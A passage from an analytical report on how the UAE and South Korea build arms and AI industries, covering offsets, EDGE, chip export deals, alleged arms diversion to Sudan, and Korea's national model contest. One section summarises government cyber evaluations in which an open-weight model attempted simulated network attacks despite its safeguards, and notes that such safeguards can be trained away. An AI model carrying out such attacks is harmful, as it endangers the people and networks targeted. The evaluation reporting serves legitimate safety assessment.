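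Neither country's export control system deals much with autonomy. Both use control lists that sort equipment by type, such as missiles, aircraft and software, rather than by whether a person approves each attack. An official can still refuse to license a weapon because it selects its own targets, but no entry on the lists requires the official to consider this.

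## The United Arab Emirates: offsets, arms and imported computing power

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) started with money, whereas Israel and Sweden had skilled weapons engineers long before they had many foreign customers. Between 2012 and 2016 the UAE was the world's third-largest importer of arms, and for three decades it has used its buying power to make foreign arms companies invest in Emirati ones. It has much less power over the suppliers of AI chips, and in that market it has to invest abroad itself.

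### From fish farms to guided bombs

The UAE set up its offset programme, now called Tawazun ("balance"), in 1992. An official told Emirates 24/7 in 2008 that a foreign contractor had to add value to the economy equal to 60 percent of its contract. Emiratis had to own at least 51 percent of any resulting venture.

The first ventures had little to do with weapons. The National's *Offshoots from arms contracts* lists fish farms, date palm research centres and language schools. Marshall (2012), in *The New Politics of Patronage*, adds luxury property, aircraft leasing and district cooling, and explains that the population was too small for heavy industry. By 2010 the government counted 40 projects worth about $2.2 billion.

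The UAE also let arms sellers meet their offset obligations by paying into state investment funds, an approach few other countries have tried. Mubadala, now one of Abu Dhabi's main sovereign wealth funds, began with money from arms sellers. It later became a founding partner of MGX, the state's AI investment company, which holds stakes in American AI companies.

Marshall argues that the programme's main function was patronage. Eight of the ten most powerful families in Abu Dhabi, as ranked by an investment bank, held shares or board seats in an average of nearly four offset companies each. But these families probably sit on boards throughout this small economy, so the figure would be more informative if compared with their involvement in companies founded without offset money. Marshall also suggests that arms makers used joint ventures to reward influential people. In 2007 the American company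 Raytheon won a $76 million missile contract from a shipbuilder, and the next year it partnered with a firm whose owner sat on the shipbuilder's board. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the partnership was a reward.

From the late 2000s, more of the money went into weapons. With the South African company Denel, the programme developed Al Tariq, a precision-guided weapon for the UAE's air force. Alrawi reports in *Tawazun Economic Council, the organisation that helped create Mubadala* that by 2017 the programme had 40 defence projects with assets of 26 billion dirhams (about $7.1 billion) and 9,600 employees. At roughly $740,000 of assets per job, it was a very expensive way to create employment, leaving aside any benefit to security.

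New rules in 2019 added AI to the technologies that can earn offset credit. They also let sellers trade spare credits, or pay 8.5 percent of any shortfall instead of making it up, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. If the 60 percent quota still applied, a company with a $1 billion contract would owe at most about $51 million, or roughly 5 percent of the contract, even if it earned no credit.

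### EDGE and its customers

In November 2019 the government merged more than 25 companies into EDGE, a state-owned arms group. Some came from Tawazun's holding company, and others from the firm that had partnered with Raytheon. In its launch statement, EDGE (2019) promised to focus on AI and autonomy, and its first chief executive, Faisal Al Bannai, wanted to disrupt "an antiquated military industry generally stifled by red tape".

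Foreign customers accounted for only about 2 percent of EDGE's business when it started and 35 percent in 2024, according to Aviation Week's *Edge Chairman Sees Export Ambition In Sight*. Its chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, put 2025 sales at $5 billion, more than 70 percent of them exports (Zawya (2026)). But he told Breaking Defense, when the order backlog was $21 billion, that exports were "a little bit over 50 percent" of sales. The order book is probably a better guide to the future. EDGE has more than $25 billion of contracts under way, about half of it for export, and the contracts run for 7 to 12 years. Al Defaiya's *EDGE Group Ends Dubai Airshow with Commitments Valued at Over US$7 Billion* (2025) called an earlier backlog of $21.1 billion entirely "international", which is hard to reconcile with Al Marar's account.

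Al Marar wants exports to make EDGE self-sufficient one day. Baykar would shrink drastically without foreign customers, but Abu Dhabi could afford to sustain EDGE with domestic orders and subsidies. Because EDGE depends less on exports, the UAE should find it easier than Turkey or Sweden to refuse a doubtful sale.

EDGE's uncrewed products include the Shadow 50, a loitering munition, and two new versions of its small Scorpio drone, which it is developing under contracts reported in Breaking Defense's *UMEX opens with $240 million in contracts to EDGE Group* (2026). In 2022 it unveiled a swarming version of its Hunter 2 drone. The UAE's defence ministry has ordered 168 uncrewed helicopters, one of the largest orders of its kind, according to Al Jundi's *EDGE Secures Globally Significant Order to Supply 168 Advanced Unmanned Helicopters*. EDGE calls the helicopters autonomous, but nothing in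 the announcement suggests they choose their own targets.

The helicopters come from Anavia, a Swiss company that EDGE acquired. Al Defaiya's *EDGE Charts Defence Manufacturing Progress at 'Make It in the Emirates 2026'* (2026) claims that the UAE makes more than 80 percent of EDGE's systems, but a system assembled in Abu Dhabi may have a foreign design or foreign parts.

EDGE still relies heavily on partners for new technology. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with the American company Anduril to build an autonomous drone called Omen. In June 2026 it partnered with Italy's Leonardo on airborne radars and sales of the M-346 jet, with a target of $4.64 billion in orders (Cabral, *Abu Dhabi's Edge teams up with Leonardo*, 2026). In September 2026 it agreed to work with South Korea's Hanwha on air defence, and the two may set up a joint venture in the UAE (TradeArabia, *EDGE, Hanwha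 forge strategic co-operation on integrated air defence system*, 2026).

EDGE now supplies the technology in deals with poorer customers. Angola's navy has received six Anavia helicopters as part of a deal worth about $1.2 billion, according to TradeArabia's *EDGE delivers six naval helicopters to Angola under $1.2bn deal* (2026). In October 2026 EDGE signed a memorandum with Morocco to explore making small arms and aircraft engines there, according to TradeArabia's *EDGE in deal to boost localised small arms production in Morocco* (2026). Morocco is asking EDGE for the kind of local production that the UAE used to demand from Raytheon.

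### Iran's attacks and the case for a military motive

The UAE had good reasons to want its own weapons. In the 2010s the United States would sell it only unarmed Predator drones, so it bought armed drones from China. In January 2022 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles and killed three people. During the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, nearly 3,000 missiles and drones targeted the country, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026).

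EDGE's factories were useful in that war. Rashid visited them for *Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE's fast-growing arms industry* (2026) and found three-shift rotations, and staff who normally worked on oil, gas and aerospace products making military parts. An ordinary importer could not have increased production that way. EDGE said the attacks had "accelerated" its plans, which suggests the plans were older (Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026*, 2026).

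A military threat explains the programme's pace in 2026 much better than its origins. The UAE spent its first offset money on fish farms, which a country mainly afraid of invasion would not have done. The aims of diversifying away from oil and rewarding influential families explain the early years better, and the commercial motive survived the war. EDGE executive Khaled Al Zaabi told Al-Monitor that being able to call the company's products battle proven was "the absolute selling point", and that demand was now "magnitudes" higher.

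### Emirati arms in Libya and Sudan

Rashid also notes growing scrutiny of where Emirati weapons end up. The UAE was breaking the arms embargo on Libya in support of Khalifa Haftar. A BBC investigation concluded that a Chinese-made Wing Loong II drone had killed 26 unarmed cadets in Tripoli in January 2020. It also found that the UAE was operating such drones from an airbase in eastern Libya at the time. The UAE denied intervening militarily and said it supported the UN peace process.

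The accusations over Sudan are more serious. Since April 2023 the Sudanese army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has carried out massacres in Darfur, a region under a UN arms embargo. The UAE was accused of sending the RSF weapons several times a week through an airport in eastern Chad, and in January 2024 a UN panel described the accusations as credible. The UAE replied that the flights carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a field hospital.

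Later investigators found physical evidence. In November 2024 Amnesty International identified armoured vehicles in RSF hands as the Nimr Ajban, made by a subsidiary of EDGE. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the UN panel was tracing mortar rounds seized from a convoy in North Darfur. Bulgaria said it had exported rounds with the same serial numbers to the UAE in 2019 and had never given permission to pass them on. France 24 traced the sale to International Golden Group, an Emirati company. According to Marshall, Tawazun had bought a 26 percent stake in the company some years earlier.

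The UAE denies arming either side and said that the panel's final report contained no findings against it. The International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without examining the evidence. Vehicles and serial numbers show where weapons were made or first sold, but someone else could have delivered them. Still, the denial is hard to believe, because the weapons evidence fits the reported flights and two Democratic members of the US Congress said in January 2025 that a government briefing had confirmed that the UAE was arming the RSF.

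The mortar rounds and armoured vehicles are ordinary weapons, the drones in Libya were imported, and none of this requires advanced autonomy. The UAE's record still matters for autonomous weapons, because the same government will decide who can buy the ones EDGE makes.

### G42, Falcon and the turn away from China

The UAE has two main AI developers. G42, a company chaired by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, builds data centres and sells AI services. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, makes the Falcon language models. Al Bannai, now EDGE's chairman, has also headed the council that oversees the institute, so the country's arms and AI programmes share some leadership.

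In September 2023 the institute released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters that led a popular ranking of open models at its release. The institute had trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia processors rented from Amazon, so even this model depended on two American companies. Its main Falcon releases in the next two years were much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters. The institute probably judged that small, efficient models were a better use of its money than competing with American companies that had far more computing power.

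G42 at first worked with both American and Chinese suppliers. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) dates the end of that strategy to 2023, when the Biden administration restricted chip exports to the UAE because of its ties to Chinese technology firms. G42 began to remove Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, along with an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments helped to shape. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

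The ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, now says, "We are not hedging," but Joshi writes that the UAE kept several important partnerships with China. G42 and an Abu Dhabi university also used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba as the starting point for the first version of K2 Think, a reasoning model they released in September 2025. American pressure has mainly concerned chips and ownership, and it did not stop Emirati developers from downloading Chinese models.

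### The terms of the five-gigawatt campus

In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42 is to build it, but according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), American companies will operate the data centres. The department says the computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and that operators must check who their customers are. The UAE also promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, which in practice mostly means keeping it from China.

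In return, the UAE agreed to invest in the United States. Al Otaiba (2025) called these "dual investments" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. The White House said the American data centres the UAE financed would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This investment is part of a broader pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, about two and a half times the UAE's annual economic output.

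The chips arrived slowly. Reuters reported that an early draft of the deal would have allowed 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November 2025 Washington approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips for G42, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The computing researcher Lennart Heim estimated that 5 gigawatts, the campus's planned capacity, could run 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, so this approval covered less than 2 percent of the campus. The first batch had arrived by May 2026, and the embassy expected the first 500 megawatts to be running that year.

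In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, replaced much of the case-by-case licensing with a list of approved recipients. The details are in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- UAE government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned companies do not count as agencies.
- Listed American AI companies and their Emirati subsidiaries have the same access.
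- Two Emirati AI companies are also on the list, but unless they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to stay on it.
- All other buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

According to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, licence-free access to military goods and advanced chips under the new rule depends on conditions and on who the recipient is. Some press reports described the rule too broadly, as removing licence requirements for the whole country.

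The demand that two Emirati companies become American is highly unusual for a sovereign AI programme. The UAE built up national companies to depend less on foreigners, but these two can most easily keep their chip supply by becoming American.

### An offset in reverse

Like an arms offset, the chip agreement makes the sale conditional on one side investing in the other's economy. The UAE receives that investment in arms deals but provides it in the chip deal.

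| | When the UAE buys weapons | When the UAE buys chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who compensates whom | The seller compensates the UAE | The UAE compensates the seller's country |
| How much | Credit worth 60 percent of the contract, before multipliers | A matching investment, so roughly 100 percent |
| What form it takes | Joint ventures, cash, training or technology | Money for data centres in the United States |
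| Who runs the local facility | A company with an Emirati majority | American companies |
| What local engineers can learn | Sometimes how to make the weapon | How to build and run data centres, but not how to make chips |
| Penalty for falling short | 8.5 percent of the shortfall, or more time | Washington can withhold further approvals |

If the UAE spends $10 billion on weapons, the sellers owe $6 billion of offset credit. They can earn that credit with $1.2 billion in cash if they qualify for the programme's highest multiplier of five. If the UAE spends $10 billion on data centres at home, it must spend another $10 billion on data centres in America.

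Emirati investors own what they buy with the second $10 billion and may profit from it, just as the seller in some arms offsets keeps a share of the joint venture. The drawbacks for the UAE are that it can't put the money where it might prefer to, and that its assets in America would be at risk if relations between the two governments broke down.

The difference is due to the buyer's bargaining power. Several countries sell good fighter aircraft, so a large buyer can make them compete. Advanced AI chips come mostly from one American company that can sell nearly everything it makes, and the US government decides which foreigners may buy them. The government bars its own agencies from encouraging arms offsets, but it asked for something very similar in the chip deal.

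### What the UAE controls and what Washington can withhold

The UAE controls the land, the electricity and the money. It also has the Falcon models, which will keep running on chips already in the country, and a growing number of engineers who know how to build large data centres. It can resell some of that expertise. In February 2026 G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras, and Joshi reports that it plans similar facilities for other governments.

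The US government controls the next shipment of chips and can change the list of approved recipients by issuing another rule. It can still require a licence for forbidden uses and users, even for companies on the list. American operators also run the campus, so the government could order them to cut off services even if every chip stayed in Abu Dhabi. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the frontier models can also be withdrawn within days.

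The UAE therefore gained computing power, income and goodwill in Washington, but little independence. Joshi concludes that it replaced its reliance on Beijing with a deeper reliance on Washington, and describes its investments in America as "geopolitical insurance". The description is fair because the United States would have more to lose by cutting off a country that finances its data centres, but the UAE still relies for protection on the government that poses the main risk.

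The deal may still have been the best one available to a country with so much capital and energy. If the UAE had kept its Chinese partners, it might have had far fewer advanced chips. Its arms offsets were also not a better bargain in every respect, since after three decades of them EDGE still needs foreign partners for much of its most advanced technology.

### Safeguards or political alignment

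Some of the conditions are real safeguards. G42 is testing a system that tracks every workload on its American chips and lets US officials see who is using them. If it works, sanctioned companies would find it much harder to rent the chips secretly. Other countries could also adopt similar systems, and in principle governments could use similar tools to check how developers train powerful AI models.

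But the system is voluntary, according to Jacob Helberg, the US official responsible for economic diplomacy, and it checks who the users are. An approved customer could therefore still train a dangerous model or use one to choose bombing targets. The Microsoft agreement covers responsible AI, but the published descriptions of the campus deal and the July rule mention no tests for dangerous capabilities and no limits on military use. Outsiders can't check the unpublished terms. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggested making the security requirements for G42's chips public.

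American officials were more open about political aims. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the deals would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region" (The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025)). The official reasons for the July rule include the UAE's support in the war against Iran and its investment in the United States, as well as its export controls.

The same rule loosened controls on weapons. Until July 2026, the UAE was on an American list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, which restricted American help with Emirati drones and missiles that could fly 300 kilometres or more. The United States then removed it from the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presented the end of restrictions on support for Emirati drone programmes as one of the benefits. Exporters still need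 authorisation for missile-related goods, but more exemptions now apply.

The bureau did not mention Sudan when it explained the rule, although the rule came only 18 months after the two members of Congress accused the UAE of arming the RSF. If Washington had wanted to use chip access to improve Emirati conduct, the diversion of weapons to Darfur was an obvious place to start. Instead, Washington required strict checks on who uses American chips and made it easier for American companies to help build Emirati drones.

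## South Korea: a national AI model and arms sold with technology

South Korea depends on the same American chips as the UAE, but it has many more engineers who can train models on them. It sells arms and offers its customers the factories and know-how that the UAE demands as a buyer. President Lee Jae-myung wants the country to become one of the top three AI powers and, by 2030, one of the top four defence industry powers. In November 2026 Lee asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won for AI, semiconductors and related projects, nearly twice the previous year's amount, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026).

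### A contest with eliminations

In June 2025 the science ministry launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt for their own products. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five teams received computing power and other support. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained, which would free more of the scarce chips for the strongest teams.

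The first round ended in January 2026 with a dispute over what "built from scratch" means. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, though the model's design can follow a published one, as most do. If the developer copies trained weights instead, the new model starts with what the old one learned from someone else's data, on someone else's chips.

On 1 January the head of a Korean startup accused one team, Upstage, of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage showed its training records at a public session the next day, and the accuser apologised. The case against Naver Cloud was stronger. Its model used weights trained by Alibaba in its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can process. The ministry ruled that teams could borrow open-source designs but had to train the weights from scratch. It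 eliminated Naver Cloud for breaking this rule and the games company NC's AI subsidiary because of its scores. It then added a startup, Motif Technologies.

This rule tests whether Korean engineers can train every part of a model. It is a poor test of independence, because Alibaba could not have withdrawn an encoder that Naver had already downloaded, and the rule did not cover the Nvidia chips that every team relied on. It therefore makes much more sense as a response to the fear of losing skills than to the fear of being cut off by foreign suppliers.

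Four teams competed in the second round, and the ministry eliminated Motif in August. It published the full results only after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed, according to *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
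| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark score, mainly because users liked its model least. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of benchmarks, and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The contest was trying both to match the frontier and to get Korean companies to use Korean AI. Eliminating Motif makes little sense for the first aim but is easier to defend for the second. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had run LG AI Research, one of the surviving teams, before taking office. This was a good reason to publish the scores from the start, though it does not show that they were unfair.

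The ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the results had helped secure South Korea's place among the "three leading AI powers". It was already third by one measure Bae cites, Stanford's AI Index, which counted eight "notable" Korean models in 2025, more than in any country except the United States and China. South Korea could still be far behind second place, however. In the same statement, reported in 서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*, Bae acknowledged that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models.

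### More than twenty times the money

By September 2026 the government had spent about 200 billion won on the contest and was reconsidering it, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). Officials said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, released as a preview in April, had raised the level of competition. Ryu said the companies in the contest agreed that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources.

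The ministry kept the contest, with two finalists due in February 2027, and added a separate frontier project. The main costs are 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality data (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). Parliament approved the ministry's budget on 2 December (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The state will take an equity stake instead of giving a grant, and private investors must match its money. At a parliamentary hearing, an opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won, or about $12 billion, including 11 trillion from private investors (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). This total is less than 2 percent of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026 alone.

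The target has changed too. Ryu now calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and hopes for a model close to China's best open ones (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). But 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, reports that the aim is to surpass the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The second aim would be much harder to meet, and the government will need to choose between the two before it can say whether the project has succeeded.

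Minister Bae told parliament that the frontier project was the minister's own proposal (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). Bae publicly made the familiar argument that "the gap between countries that have frontier AI and those that do not" could grow much wider. Bae also mentioned cyberattacks, and Ryu called the future model a national security asset.

Security may well have influenced the size of the project, since Mythos was known for finding software vulnerabilities. But the original contest began ten months before Mythos appeared and a year before the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. The ministry sent its draft budget to the finance authorities on 29 May 2026, shortly before the cut-off, and lawmakers have asked to see it. If the draft already included the frontier project, the cut-off cannot have been the original reason for the project.

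Critics doubt that the country needs both programmes. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, leaving little use for the national one. In the same article, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Bae replies that many industries need cheaper, specialised models. They do, but they could adapt open-weight models that already exist.

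Korean AI companies have a small home market, as do arms makers, which depend on exports for that reason. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the state to be the AI companies' first customer so that they can show other buyers a record of deliveries (김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Arms makers ask their own armed forces to buy early for the same reason. The government has already started doing this for AI and will spend 250 billion won in 2027 on a public chatbot service that runs on Korean models and can handle ten million users a day. At full capacity, that comes to 25,000 won, or less than $20, per daily user.

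### How far behind a fixed budget leaves a country

A country like South Korea faces two opposing trends. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took $600 million of computing power last year could be matched for $100 million today.

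A simple model combines the two. Suppose the leader's training budget is k times the follower's and grows by a factor of g each year, while methods become a times more efficient. Both can use the same methods at once. The leader's results then improve as if its computing power grew by g × a each year, so the follower's lag in years is L = ln k / ln(g × a). With a = 6 and a leader that starts with ten times the follower's budget, the lag is:

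| | Leader's spending doubles each year | Leader's spending grows 3.5-fold each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 11 months | 9 months |
| After one year, follower's budget unchanged | 14 months | 14 months |
| After two years, follower's budget unchanged | 18 months | 19 months |

The follower's models improve quickly throughout, as if its computing power grew sixfold each year. It still falls further behind because the leader gains from the same methods and also spends more. A one-time investment therefore gives the country's hospitals and factories much better AI but does not keep the country near the frontier. This calculation is rough because it equates spending with computing power, although chips get cheaper, and ignores the delay with which followers usually learn of new methods.

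Training may also need less computing power than outsiders have assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

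South Korea's contest is still well below that level. The ministry gives each team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors. If each processor performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 1,000 running continuously for six months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25, a sixth of 10^26. The frontier project's 10,000 processors would exceed 10^26 in the same time even if they were no faster than a B200. The project could therefore plausibly carry out a training run as large as most of Anthropic's. But a developer also needs computing power for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for such research. South Korea would have much less of it for these experiments.

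Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Under the formula above, a three-month lag means that the leader has only about twice the follower's resources. Moonshot probably has far less than half of what the leading American developers have, so either it uses its resources unusually well or the index Raschka used understates its lag. South Korea could achieve the same efficiency, but its budget doesn't guarantee it.

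### What open Korean models add to the danger

The Korean contest also spreads AI capability abroad, because its teams publish their models' weights. All five first-round models were available for download by January 2026, including SK Telecom's A.X K1, whose licence allows almost any use. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with fairly little extra training, so the most useful safety test measures what the model can do without them.

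The contest's scoring does little to encourage such tests, since it awards points for benchmarks, expert opinion and user opinion but has no separate category for safety. The ministry did praise LG's model for reliability and risk management. LG has also developed its own safety benchmark, which covers sensitive Korean subjects as well as more universal harms. That benchmark is useful for a chatbot, but it does little to measure whether the model could help a hacker. No company on the three remaining teams was an original signatory of the frontier safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

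South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks. The threshold is 10^26 operations, so by the calculation above no model in the contest should reach it. The frontier project might, but if Kaplan is right about Claude, a Korean developer could approach the frontier while staying below the threshold. The government has also postponed fines for at least a year. Few countries do more, and Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

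How much danger a Korean model adds depends on what people can already download, and the best public evidence concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had promised to release the full weights by 27 July, so the two governments could warn people but had little time to do more. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

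| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running any code the attacker chooses, in 41 tasks based on real browser-engine flaws | 0 tasks | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on that network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on the browser-engine benchmark, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. It also attempted the attacks despite its safeguards. The simulated network was weakly defended, but a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through it.

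These results show both a gap and a danger. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have used those models as freely. The sample was also small, and one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate between under 1 percent and about 45 percent. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, roughly twice Raschka's estimate for general ability.

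The current Korean models probably offer criminals little that Kimi K3 doesn't. A criminal who wants the most capable downloadable model would choose a Chinese one, and general benchmarks don't suggest that the Korean ones are better at hacking. They might still help people who want a smaller model or better Korean, for example to write convincing scam messages to South Koreans. The Korean models also give other countries an alternative to relying on China. Chatham House considers open models from abroad much better for middle powers than closed ones, though still a source of dependence.

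That conclusion would no longer hold if the frontier project met its more ambitious target. A Korean model that surpassed Moonshot's and had downloadable weights would increase the hacking ability available to everyone. The government could not then argue that the capability was already public, because it would have funded the model that made it public. It should decide whether to allow open release before it picks the companies, while it can still make the release terms a condition of the investment.

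### Tanks for Poland, with a factory

South Korea's arms exports grew out of the military threat from North Korea, which has kept the South buying tanks and artillery for decades, including years when European armies bought very few. South Korean factories were therefore still running when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Poland gave Ukraine more than 200 of its own tanks and needed replacements quickly. That July it signed framework agreements for nearly 1,000 K2 tanks, more than 600 K9 howitzers and 48 FA-50 light fighters. Ten tanks and 24 howitzers arrived in December, little more than three months after the first firm contracts.

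The Polish government also wanted to make the tanks at home, and had talked of building more than 800 there. But framework agreements do not oblige anyone to buy, and Poland has ordered far fewer. The first contract, in August 2022, covered 180 tanks from South Korea for about $3.4 billion. The second, in August 2025, covered another 180 for about $6.5 billion, with 61 to be assembled in Gliwice in southern Poland. Poland will therefore assemble only about one in six of the tanks it has ordered so far.

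The average price per tank rose from roughly $19 million to $36 million. The higher price also covers 81 support vehicles and technology transfer, and some of the later tanks are a more advanced version, so the share of the increase that comes from local assembly can't be determined. The increase is still consistent with the general finding that buyers pay for their own offsets.

South Korea changed its rules to keep its arms sales to Poland going. Poland relied heavily on South Korean loans, and the state export bank was close to its legal limit on lending to one customer. In February 2024 parliament raised the bank's capital ceiling from 15 trillion to 25 trillion won, which let it lend more. The change gave South Korean taxpayers a larger stake in a single foreign customer, though it had nothing to do with weapons safety.

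These exports have also made refusals to supply arms less effective, including South Korea's own. Germany would not supply engines for Turkey's Altay tank, whose design drew on K2 technology, so Turkey bought Korean engines and transmissions. South Korea declined to send lethal weapons to Ukraine, but it approved Poland's transfer of Krab howitzers, which have a Korean chassis, and Ukraine used them in battle. A government's policy on direct sales controls much less of where its technology ends up once its industry also sells components and know-how.

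### Sentry guns and the KAIST boycott

South Korea also worked on autonomous weapons long before the current AI boom. In 2006, Samsung's arms business developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun for the border with North Korea, where very few people have a legitimate reason to be. The gun can detect and track intruders, but reports conflict on whether it could fire without an operator. Another Korean company, DoDAAM, sold its Super aEgis II gun turret to the UAE and Qatar. DoDAAM's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that the company added a requirement for human approval after customers asked for safeguards.

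The military threat from North Korea explains much of this work. In December 2022 five small North Korean drones crossed the border, and South Korean forces failed to shoot any of them down. The armed forces set up a drone command the next year. In 2024 they bought Warmate loitering munitions from Poland's WB Group, though a government mainly concerned with protecting its own industry would probably have waited for a Korean design. WB Group now has a joint venture with the South Korean arms maker Hanwha to produce rockets in Poland.

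Foreign academics made the best-known attempt to restrain South Korean work on autonomy. In February 2018 KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university, opened a military AI centre with Hanwha. Its announced projects included navigation for large uncrewed submarines, AI-based command systems, and software to recognise and track objects. Press reports suggested that the centre might also develop autonomous weapons.

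In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them on research. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, organised the boycott, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group wanted a promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, denied any such plans and promised that the university would not do such research. The researchers called off the boycott within days.

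The threat worked because KAIST depends on its international reputation and gave up little by agreeing. The centre stayed open, and outsiders could not easily check whether its object-tracking software ended up in a weapon. The promise also did not bind Hanwha, which had bought Samsung's arms business, including the sentry gun, three years earlier. Hanwha was more vulnerable to pressure from investors than to a boycott by professors. European funds had excluded it for making cluster munitions, and it split off that business in 2020. South Korea hosted a summit on the responsible use of military AI in 2024.

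### Who makes the case in both fields

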